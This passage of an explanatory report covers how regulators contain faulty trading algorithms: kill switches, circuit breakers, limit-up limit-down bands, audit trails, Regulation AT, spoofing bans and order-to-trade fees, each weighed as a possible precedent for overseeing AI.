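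Staff may hesitate to press the switch because of these costs. Suppose an unnecessary stop would cost $200,000 and a real fault would cost $10 million a minute. Waiting another minute to be sure makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is below 2 per cent. But an employee who stops a system that is working properly has to explain the loss, and the losses prevented by stopping a faulty one early are hard to measure. Article 14 requires a policy on using the switch, and naming the conditions for a stop in that policy would make it easier for staff to act before they are certain.

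Kill switches can harm the market when many firms use them, even if each firm has good reason to stop trading. In 2013, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported industry concerns that the switches could backfire. The flash crash had already shown how this could happen, when many firms' automatic pauses took effect together and left sellers with few buyers. A kill switch at the clearing level could have a similar effect by stopping healthy trading firms along with the faulty one.

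The flash crash also had no single faulty program to stop, because the programs involved were working as designed. No one can be sure of seeing a firm's whole position, because the firm may trade through several brokers and exchanges. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly. A market-wide halt doesn't require anyone to decide which firm to stop.

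## Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading once prices have moved by a set amount, no matter who moved them, and nobody has to decide whether the move is justified. A price band leaves trading open but allows trades only within a range around a recent price. Both controls also stop people who have good reasons to trade, and some economists think the prospect of a halt makes investors sell sooner.

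### Halting the whole US market

The US market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. The SEC lists three thresholds, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The table shows what each one triggers, using a previous close of 6,000 as an example.

| Level | Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
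| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A halt covers all US shares and share options, and the CME stops its share-index futures at the same time. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day, so if the index falls by 8 per cent, recovers and falls by 8 per cent again, trading continues through the second fall.

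US exchanges adopted these thresholds as a pilot in 2012. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2020), the halts are meant for falls so severe that they "may exhaust market liquidity", meaning too few buyers remain. The pilot became permanent in March 2022, with the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

The older rules halted trading only if the Dow fell by at least 10 per cent, which did not happen on 6 May 2010. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6 per cent at its lowest that afternoon, so the present rules would have halted the market. The halt would have come too late to prevent most of the fall in E-mini futures, but probably early enough to prevent many of the share trades at a penny.

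### A $100 share under limit-up limit-down

A market-wide halt does not help when one share collapses on a calm day. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices had moved too far. In April 2013 they began to replace these with limit-up limit-down, which also prevents trades at extreme prices. It works as follows for a large company's share that has been trading at $100.

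1. The processors that combine data from all the exchanges calculate a reference price, the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. Here it is $100. They check it every 30 seconds or so and change it only if the new average differs by at least 1 per cent.
2. The processors set a band of 5 per cent on either side, from $95 to $105. Exchanges must prevent trades outside it.
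3. Heavy selling uses up all the buy orders at $95 or above. The lowest offer is now $95, the bottom of the band, and nobody takes it. The share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes.
5. The listing exchange then holds an auction to find one price at which buyers and sellers can trade. If that price is $93, it becomes the new reference price, and the new band runs from $88.35 to $97.65. If too many sellers remain, the exchange extends the auction and gradually allows a wider range of prices.

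Bands are wider for riskier shares. They are 10 per cent for most smaller companies and 20 per cent for shares priced between $0.75 and $3. For large companies, they double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands catch sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost 1 per cent of its price every minute would be down about 45 per cent after an hour without reaching the bottom of a 5 per cent band. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous day's close, so it catches a slow fall if the whole market is falling.

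The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 pauses that year, about 43 per trading day and 22.5 per cent more than in 2024. Shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, and only 11 per cent of these led to a pause. In the other cases, buyers arrived or sellers withdrew within the 15 seconds. About 65 per cent of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more.

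The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But its report mostly counts events and does not measure whether prices after a pause were more accurate than they would have been without one.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent, provides some better evidence. The SEC's economists found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on their method. The exchanges also cancelled fewer trades, which matters because uncertainty about cancellations gave buyers a reason to stay away in 2010. But in 2019 exchanges could still cancel some trades made within the bands, and a securities industry association wanted all such trades to stand.

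### Overnight trading

These bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but US exchanges are preparing to trade shares for 23 hours a day, five days a week. In August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to start on 6 December 2026.

The overnight bands stay fixed all night and are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and then falls to $96 after the company reports poor results, it can trade overnight between $76.80 and $120. Using both prices keeps the band from depending only on a close that the evening's news has made out of date.

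Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches the limit at night. The listing exchange can choose to halt the share, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. The SEC reasoned that trading should resume when more buyers and sellers are present.

The 20 per cent figure comes from existing overnight trading platforms, not from evidence about what exchanges will need. With bands that wide, a faulty program could push a share down by almost a fifth in a thin market without any automatic interruption. The SEC treats the design as temporary, and the exchanges must study overnight trading before they propose a final version. There are no bands from 4 a.m. until 9:30 a.m., so that prices can respond freely to the company announcements that often come out in those hours.

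### Different halts on each European exchange

Article 48 of MiFID II requires each EU trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a significant price move over a short period. EU law sets no common percentages, so each venue chooses its own thresholds, taking account of how easily the asset trades, how the market works and who uses it. ESMA's guidelines and RTS 7, the detailed standard for trading venues, add requirements.

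European venues generally compare prices with both a dynamic reference, which is recent, such as the last trade price, and a static reference, which stays the same for longer, such as the opening auction price. Suppose a share opens at €100 and the venue allows moves of 3 per cent from the last trade and 8 per cent from the opening price. A single order that would take the price from €100 to €96 triggers the dynamic limit. A series of small falls triggers the static limit once the price goes below €92. The static limit therefore catches a steady decline that the US bands for single shares can miss.

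Local thresholds can fit local conditions, but they make it harder to stop trading everywhere at once. A venue that halts trading in a share must inform its national authority if the venue is important for that share. Authorities then consider whether other venues should stop too. In the United States, a pause in one share automatically applies to every venue.

European shares fell on 2 May 2022 after Citigroup's mistaken sale. The EU had no common index threshold that could stop trading in all the affected countries together. Halts on individual venues may have interrupted trading in some shares, but the sale ended because the trader cancelled it. The continental index was down only about 4 per cent, so even a circuit breaker with the US thresholds would not have triggered.

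EU lawmakers revised Article 48 in 2024 in response to the 2022 energy crisis. Venues must now also be able to halt trading in emergencies and must publish the principles behind their thresholds. If a venue fails to act in disorderly conditions, national authorities must be able to intervene.

ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS)* (2025) contains a proposed replacement for RTS 7 that would normally require both static and dynamic limits and would make venues review their method at least once a year. ESMA dropped a proposal that venues publish information every year on how often their breakers triggered, after respondents warned that the figures could mislead the public or help manipulators. Supervisors would still receive a description of the halts, but outside researchers would find it harder to judge whether the thresholds work.

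The replacement does not appear to have become law yet, and the old standard and guidelines apply until it does. The European Commission (2025) shelved 115 financial rules until at least October 2027, but this one was not on the list. Another standard from the same ESMA report was published as law in June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026).

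### 24 August 2015

The US bands had their hardest test on a Monday when fears about China's economy sent share prices down sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 fell by about 5.3 per cent at its lowest, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But trading in individual securities paused 1,278 times, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

Exchange-traded funds suffered most. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but arbitrage firms need reliable prices for those shares and a way to trade them. When trading in some shares is paused or has not opened, the firms may have neither, so they offer lower prices for the fund or stop trading it. According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said that some funds and similar products had traded far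 below the value of their assets.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused at least once. Among the 926 funds they examined in detail, funds in the quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose waiting orders had shrunk most were five times as likely to pause as those whose orders had shrunk least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500, with a 21-fold difference in the likelihood of a pause between the top and bottom quarters. A fund's size and usual daily dollar trading volume did not predict pauses.

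This suggests that investors rushed to sell funds that represented the whole US market just as the usual buyers withdrew. The study shows that large funds were no safer than small ones, but it does not show who withdrew or why.

The pauses then slowed the recovery. For example, a fund worth $50 that had fallen to $35, with a 5 per cent band, could rise only to $36.75 before the next pause. If every auction reopened the fund at the edge of its band, the fund would need seven pauses, or at least 35 minutes, to get back above $49. An auction could produce a higher price, but many did not attract enough orders to do so.

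Since November 2017, trading in a paused security has had to wait for an auction on its listing exchange, which brings more of the orders together. The exchanges also agreed to extend auctions and widen their price ranges in steps, so that a security can return to a realistic price without a series of pauses.

In 2019 the SEC approved the removal of the wider price bands used at the start of the trading day. The bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes and then narrowed abruptly at 9:45. More than 21 per cent of all limit states and pauses occurred in the next five minutes, partly because traders had not updated their quotes. By 2019, no morning like that of August 2015 had tested the new auctions, so the evidence for them came from calmer days and a volatile period in February 2018.

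### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker first triggered on 27 October 1997 (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). It did not trigger again until the COVID pandemic, when it halted the market four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 per cent threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
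| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts, and they formed a working group with advisers from the industry. Its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and had calmed the market without causing harm. The breaker clearly did stop and restart trading everywhere together. It is harder to establish whether it calmed investors, because nobody knows what would have happened on those four days without a halt.

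The index closed down by more than the 7 per cent threshold on three of the four days, so the halts did not stop shares from falling. Investors were responding to a pandemic, which a pause in trading could not change. But none of the falls reached 13 per cent, although the one on 16 March came close.

The breaker did not trigger in 2025. The largest fall came on 4 April, when the index lost 6 per cent after the US government announced new tariffs.

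### The magnet effect

A known threshold may draw prices towards it, because investors sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) set out an early theory of it.

Suppose an investor has to sell some shares by the end of the day. Selling them immediately would cost 0.6 per cent more than selling them gradually, but the investor expects to lose 3 per cent if trading halts in the meantime. Selling immediately is worthwhile once the chance of a halt exceeds 20 per cent (0.6 ÷ 3). Each sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt and gives other investors a reason to sell.

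Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect from a model in which nobody panics or makes mistakes. Investors in the model disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. While the market is open, the optimists can make sure they are able to repay their debts by selling a few shares whenever the price falls, but they can't sell once it closes.

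For example, an optimist with $100 of savings borrows another $100 and owns $200 of shares. If the price halves during a closure, the savings are gone. To avoid this risk, the optimist must sell $100 of shares and repay the debt before the market closes. Only the pessimists can buy the shares, and they will pay less. The price at closure therefore depends on the pessimists' opinion. Investors know this in advance, so the price is lower and more volatile even before the threshold is near. The breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

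The model shows that a magnet effect can arise even when investors are rational, but it cannot show that breakers do more harm than good. It leaves out the faulty programs and missing buyers that regulators had in mind, and trading otherwise works perfectly, so a halt cannot improve it. The main version also closes the market for the rest of the day, which harms a trapped investor much more than a 15-minute pause would.

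Evidence from real markets is mixed, and it is hard to interpret because falling prices often keep falling even without a threshold. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, where prices could move by at most 7 per cent a day. They found a magnet effect near the upper limit, with prices accelerating as they approached it, but only weak evidence of one near the lower limit.

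Two other studies found no such effect. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) compared futures on Japan's Nikkei index traded in Osaka, where price limits were strict, with those traded in Singapore, where the limits were looser. Prices in Osaka showed no sign of being drawn to the limits. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, reached a similar conclusion about Spanish shares, which went into a short auction when they hit a limit.

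These results are compatible if the strength of the effect depends on what an investor loses by waiting. In Taiwan, the limit lasted for the rest of the day. A trader in Osaka could trade in Singapore instead, and a trader in Spain had to wait only a few minutes for the auction.

The US halts of March 2020 provide little further evidence. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came almost immediately, before investors could react to an approaching threshold during regular trading. The fourth, on 18 March, followed several hours of trading.

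### China's breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent in only about six minutes. On 7 January the market closed for the day within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and acknowledged that it had produced a magnet effect.

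The speed of the second falls fits the theory well. After one halt, investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day. Under the US rules, the market has to fall by another 6 points after the first halt, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes. Chinese share prices had moved by 5 per cent on many days in 2015, so an ordinary bad day could trigger the first halt. Buyers were also discouraged by a rule that shares bought after the first halt could not be sold until the following day.

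The breaker probably made the falls faster on two days, but there were other causes. China's currency was weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. Share prices rose on the day after the breaker was suspended but fell again later, and the CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value in January.

### When a pause helps

A pause is most useful when buyers exist but are not in the market at that moment. In May 2010, E-mini futures prices recovered after a five-second pause, though the economic news had not changed. A pause can also give a firm time to find its own mistake, but a program that is still faulty when trading resumes will continue to malfunction.

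Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped the market find a suitable price. But after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Pauses therefore seem to work better for gathering orders for an auction than for calming people down, which supports the changes to reopening auctions after August 2015.

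If investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less, a pause only delays the fall. It can also push selling into a related market that remains open. On some days in March 2020, E-mini futures fell by 5 per cent before the opening, the most that the CME then allowed overnight. Investors could still sell SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, and its price fell further. The CME later widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent, the same as the first daytime threshold.

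US market-wide halts avoid this problem during the day by stopping shares, options and index futures together. The problem remains when only a single share is paused, because funds that hold it can keep trading without a reliable price for it. In Europe, selling can move to another venue that trades the same share until an authority halts trading there as well. If that venue is in London, EU authorities cannot order it to halt trading.

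## What supervisors can see, punish and forbid

The controls described so far operate inside trading firms and exchanges. Public authorities license the firms, collect records of their orders, punish failures and forbid some kinds of trading. These bans complicate the premise that states added oversight instead of prohibiting trading algorithms. Lawmakers also considered stronger restrictions, and their reasons for dropping most of them show how far they were willing to go.

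### Licences, notices and tags

In the EU, a firm that trades only with its own money often does not need a licence. It loses that exemption if it uses a high-frequency technique or reaches an exchange through direct electronic access, according to ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). One test of high frequency is an average of at least two messages a second in a single instrument, or about 61,000 in an 8.5-hour trading day. National authorities told ESMA that no firm had needed a licence solely because it used a high-frequency technique, probably because such firms are exchange members or use direct electronic access and need one anyway.

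Any investment firm that trades by algorithm on an exchange must notify its own national authority and the authority that supervises the exchange. Authorities in 18 countries reported notices from 246 firms, 81 of them in Germany. A firm does not have to submit each program for approval, but its national authority can ask for a description of its strategies, its trading limits, its main controls and the details of its tests.

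EU law also requires firms to tag each algorithm with an identifier, and their transaction reports show which algorithm was responsible for a trade. An investigator can therefore separate one algorithm's trades from the rest of the firm's, though the identifier does not show why the algorithm traded.

Germany tried tagging and notification first, in a 2013 law on high-frequency trading. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* summarises a study of the law by Coombs (2016), based on 15 individual and group interviews with compliance officers, technology staff and regulators. Firms interpreted the tagging rules "creatively", so their tags were inconsistent, and it was hard to keep notices up to date as the algorithms changed. Some small firms openly broke the rules because they did not understand programs they had bought. But some interviewees thought the law had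 made high-frequency firms more professional.

The British government study *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (Foresight, 2012) doubted that notifying regulators of algorithms would do much to prevent instability, and expected the costs to be excessive. The EU's version is cheaper than a full register of programs because supervisors ask for details only when they want them, but this means they may not look at a program until something has gone wrong.

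### The US audit trail

US supervisors' main tool is a database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Before it existed, the SEC relied largely on a system that contained only completed trades, which was of little use against spoofing because spoofers place orders that never trade. The CAT records when a broker receives or creates an order, where the order goes, and whether someone changes, cancels or executes it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the CAT links these events into one history for each order, even if the order passes through several firms.

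The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the flash crash, but the exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024. It covers shares and share options, so it would not contain the E-mini futures orders that began the crash.

The CAT has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times what its designers had planned for. Cost cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

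Privacy was another objection. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth from the database. Investigators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, and to fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are open until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman expected the transition to last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Several exchanges and trading firms favour public funding, which would spare them the fees. It would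 also make the regulators' best view of the share market depend on Congress's spending decisions.

At these speeds, even complete records may not show on their own which firm acted first. Under the proposal, most firms' clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two compliant clocks could therefore differ by 100 milliseconds, which is at least 10,000 times the length of the typical race that Aquilina and colleagues measured.

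### The dispute over Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to go further in December 2015, when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The proposal would have required certain firms that traded futures by algorithm to register even if they held no customers' money, and it prescribed risk controls and tests. Its most disputed part concerned source code, the instructions that make up a program. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*, registered firms would have had to store the code for their trading algorithms and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

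Firms objected that their source code was their most valuable property. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* explains that a copy in a regulator's database might reach their competitors. Firms also called the proposed controls redundant and too detailed. In November 2016 the CFTC issued a revised version that cut the layers of controls from three to two and changed the source code provisions, but the opposition continued.

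The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 by three votes to two. It proposed three short principles in its place and adopted them that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through risk controls, and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. They contain no registration requirement and no testing rules for trading firms, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT Hello Electronic Trading Principles*.

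In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have required a fixed list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than half. He said exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC and needed freedom to change their controls, and that the CFTC could still act against an exchange whose controls were objectively unreasonable. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that firms and exchanges already had reasons to prevent accidents, and called access to code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional".

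Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the new proposal, pointed out that the old rule ran to more than six pages and the principles to three sentences. The principles left "market disruption" undefined, and the CFTC thought that exchanges might already comply. Behnam also cited an incident in September and October 2019, when data traffic in Eurodollar futures, which track interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. In response, the exchange raised its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought that compulsory limits on messages could have prevented the incident. Dan Berkovitz supported consulting on the principles but opposed the withdrawal. He said that parts of Regulation AT might have been "a bridge too far", but that it had rightly put controls on the firms where orders originate.

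Losing easy access to source code probably hurt the CFTC less than losing the rest of its plan, though the fight over code drew the most attention. Reading the code before the flash crash would not have revealed the danger, which came from programs reacting to one another. At Knight, an inspector who read the new code would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was an old program on one server. Code is more useful after an incident, when investigators can subpoena it. Compulsory tests and controls at trading firms could have prevented some incidents. Quintenz's point about incentives is right for losses that fall on the firm, but Merrill Lynch had installed every main check and set its limits too high to catch most errors.

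Europe and the United States differ most in how they regulate algorithmic futures trading. An EU firm must comply with each article of RTS 6, while a US firm answers mainly to its exchange and its broker.

### What the law forbids

The clearest ban is on spoofing. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the financial crisis, made it illegal in futures markets. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, treats algorithmic orders as manipulation if they mislead others about supply or demand, disrupt the exchange's systems, or make genuine orders harder to find.

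The US ban depends on intent, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. The 2015 trial of the futures trader Michael Coscia, the first criminal trial under the ban, shows how prosecutors can prove intent when a program places the orders. Coscia's software put a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of the small orders traded, but only 0.08 per cent of the large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. A written program can be better evidence of a plan than a human trader's memory. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

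Regulators also banned two practices that they considered dangerous in themselves. In a single month in 2010, the SEC ended clients' unfiltered access to exchanges and approved exchange rules against stub quotes, which had produced the penny trades of the flash crash. Market makers must now quote within a set distance of the market price.

### Half a second in the order book

In October 2012 the European Parliament voted to require orders to stay in the order book for at least 500 milliseconds before firms could cancel them, a restriction that would have affected every fast firm. Supporters hoped it would make displayed orders more dependable and discourage firms from flooding exchanges with orders they did not mean to keep.

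Half a second is at least 50,000 times as long as a typical race between traders to act on new information. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at €10.00 and news then cuts their value to €9.95. The firm would normally try to cancel the order. If it has to leave the order in place for half a second, faster traders sell to it and it loses €50. If this happens to one order in 20, the average loss is €2.50 per order, which the firm has to recover by quoting worse prices to everyone.

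Foresight's final report, published in the same week as the vote, argued against resting times. It found that computer trading had generally made trading cheaper and easier, and the academics who reviewed the proposal doubted that resting times would help. The evidence was thin on both sides because hardly any market had tried such a rule. Member states' governments did not support it, and negotiators left it out of the January 2014 deal on MiFID II.

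A minimum resting time of half a second would have done little in the flash crash, because the E-mini fell for several minutes and buyers could still have cancelled their orders after the delay. It might even have made the crash worse if nervous market makers had posted fewer orders because they could not withdraw them immediately.

### Charging for cancelled orders

MiFID II includes a milder measure against excessive messages. Exchanges must limit each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, calculated as the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one. A firm that sends 1,000 orders and makes 10 trades has a ratio of 99. Exchanges also calculate the ratio by volume. Most charge a penalty fee to firms that exceed the limit. Exchanges set the maximum themselves, and ESMA found that it ranged from 50 to 5,000 for ordinary members. The highest for market makers was 5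 million, which is unlikely to restrain anyone. The ratio also fails to identify some dangerous programs. Knight's router, for example, would have had a low ratio because its orders kept resulting in trades.

France and Italy introduced taxes with a similar aim. From August 2012, France charged high-frequency firms 0.01 per cent of the value of the orders they changed or cancelled beyond 80 per cent of their orders in a day. From 2013, Italy charged 0.02 per cent beyond a threshold of 60 per cent, but counted only changes and cancellations made within half a second. A firm that sent €100 million of orders in one share in a day and cancelled €90 million of them within half a second would owe €1,000 in France (0.01 per cent of €10 million) and €6,000 in Italy (0.02 per cent of €30 million). The French tax raised almost nothing because it exempted market making and applied only to firms operating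 in France.

The effect of these taxes is hard to isolate because both countries also began taxing ordinary share purchases at about the same time. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) found that trading fell after the broader French tax and that market quality did not improve. *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) studied a fee that the Italian exchange introduced in April 2012, before the tax, for members with high order-to-trade ratios. It found that trading large amounts without moving the price became harder. Charges on cancellation seem to fall on market makers, who have to cancel often.

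### Making speed matter less

Some exchanges have tried to reduce the reward for speed by using a speed bump, which is a deliberate delay, instead of penalising fast firms. The US exchange IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Many of the orders waiting on IEX follow the midpoint between the best bid and ask on all exchanges. If the midpoint drops from $10.01 to $9.99, a fast trader would like to sell to a waiting buyer at the old price. But IEX lowers the buyer's price to $9.99 while the trader's order is still in the coil.

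Other exchanges delay only the traders who want to trade immediately, which gives market makers time to cancel their quotes. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha adopted this design in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that it helped market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs elsewhere, because Alpha's market makers could see trades on other exchanges and cancel before the rest of a large order arrived. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from a US exchange run by Cboe.

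Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a more thorough change. They argued that firms race for speed because exchanges process orders one at a time, so somebody always comes first. Their evidence came from price gaps between E-mini futures and the index fund SPY. The typical arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, after firms had spent heavily on speed, but each one was still worth about as much to the fastest firm.

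One proposed solution to the race for speed is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then trades them all at one price. Suppose a market maker is bidding $10.00 for a share when public news cuts its value to $9.90. In a continuous market, ten firms race to sell at $10.00 and the first one makes 10 cents a share. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel. If it does not, the ten firms have to compete by offering lower prices, which pushes the auction price towards $9.90. A speed advantage of 10 millionths of a second matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which is one chance in 10,000.

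Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent, but their estimate comes from races in continuous markets, not from a market that switched to auctions. Foresight thought making auctions the only way to trade would be draconian. If one exchange switched alone, traders could keep racing elsewhere. Cboe has run optional auctions of this kind in Europe since 2015. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020.

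Neither speed bumps nor batch auctions would give a person time to check an order. They address the cost of the race for speed more than the danger of a faulty program. Regulators have let exchanges decide whether to try them.

### Do the penalties deter?

Punishment has to serve a different purpose for manipulation than for accidents. A spoofer weighs the gain against the chance of being caught, *p*. If spoofing earns *G*, and a caught spoofer gives up *G* and pays a further *X*, the expected result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pX*. Spoofing therefore loses money on average once *p* exceeds *G* ÷ (*G* + *X*). The table applies this to three CFTC settlements.

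| Case | Gains given up | Further payments | Chance of being caught that makes spoofing unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navinder Sarao (2016) | $12.9m | $25.7m | 33% |
| Tower Research, a high-frequency firm (2019) | $10.5m | $57.0m | 16% |
| JPMorgan (2020) | $172m | $748m | 19% |

These percentages are probably too low, because the gains in a settlement are negotiated and may leave out trades that investigators could not prove. JPMorgan's traders spoofed for about eight years before the bank settled, which suggests that the risk of being caught looked small. Better order records raise that risk, and for an individual trader, prison or a trading ban can matter more than any fine. Better records and personal penalties together make deterrence more credible for spoofing than for anything else in the regime.

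Nobody plans an accident, so a fine can work only by making firms spend more on prevention. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and would prevent an error that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The error would cost the firm $30 million and other investors $40 million. The firm ought to buy the control, because it would save the firm and other investors an average of $1.4 million a year in total. But only $600,000 of that saving would go to the firm, which is less than the control costs. A fine of more than $20 million after every such error would change the firm's decision.

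By this standard, the fines have been uneven. Knight's fine was tiny compared with its loss. Citigroup's British fines exceeded its trading loss but equaled only about two days of the group's 2024 profit. The comparison with profit matters less than it seems to, because a firm that weighs costs and benefits should respond to the same fine whether it is rich or poor. A more serious weakness is that supervisors rarely punish bad controls that have not yet caused an accident. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* cites research that found Britain was one of the few European countries where authorities and exchanges were known to have intervened over weak controls.

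### Bans on conduct

The United States and the EU chose to oversee algorithmic and high-frequency trading rather than ban it, and the EU dropped a proposed resting time that would have come closest to a ban for market makers. But both also banned specific practices. Spoofing, unfiltered access and stub quotes were easier to forbid because regulators could define them fairly precisely and legitimate firms could carry on without them. An argument that uses trading as a precedent for other kinds of AI therefore has to include those bans.

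## What the record since 2010 shows

Since 2010, no faulty trading program has brought down a clearing house or closed a major share market for days. Those who see trading rules as a model for overseeing AI credit this to oversight. Testing that claim requires measuring the harm that did occur and separating the effect of the rules from the effects of other things that kept markets working.

### What would count as containment

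"Tolerable" harm is too vague to test, but five quantities make it more definite:

- how often prices make extreme moves, for example per share per year;
- how large the moves are;
- how much of each move prices recover, and how quickly;
- how much of the loss falls on the firm that caused it;
- whether one firm's failure brings down others.

Researchers express recovery as a ratio. If a share falls from $100 to $98 and then trades at $99.50, it has regained $1.50 of the $2 it lost, a ratio of 0.75.

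No regulator has said what values would be acceptable. A reasonable standard has three conditions: prices recover within the day, the firm at fault pays most of the cost, and no other firm fails. Knight's collapse in 2012 met the third condition, since new investors put in $400 million within a week and no other firm failed. The flash crash met the first condition but probably not the second. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said in September 2010 that the crash had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop orders. She calculated that if those orders sold at 10 per cent below the day's closing price, small investors lost more than $200 million.

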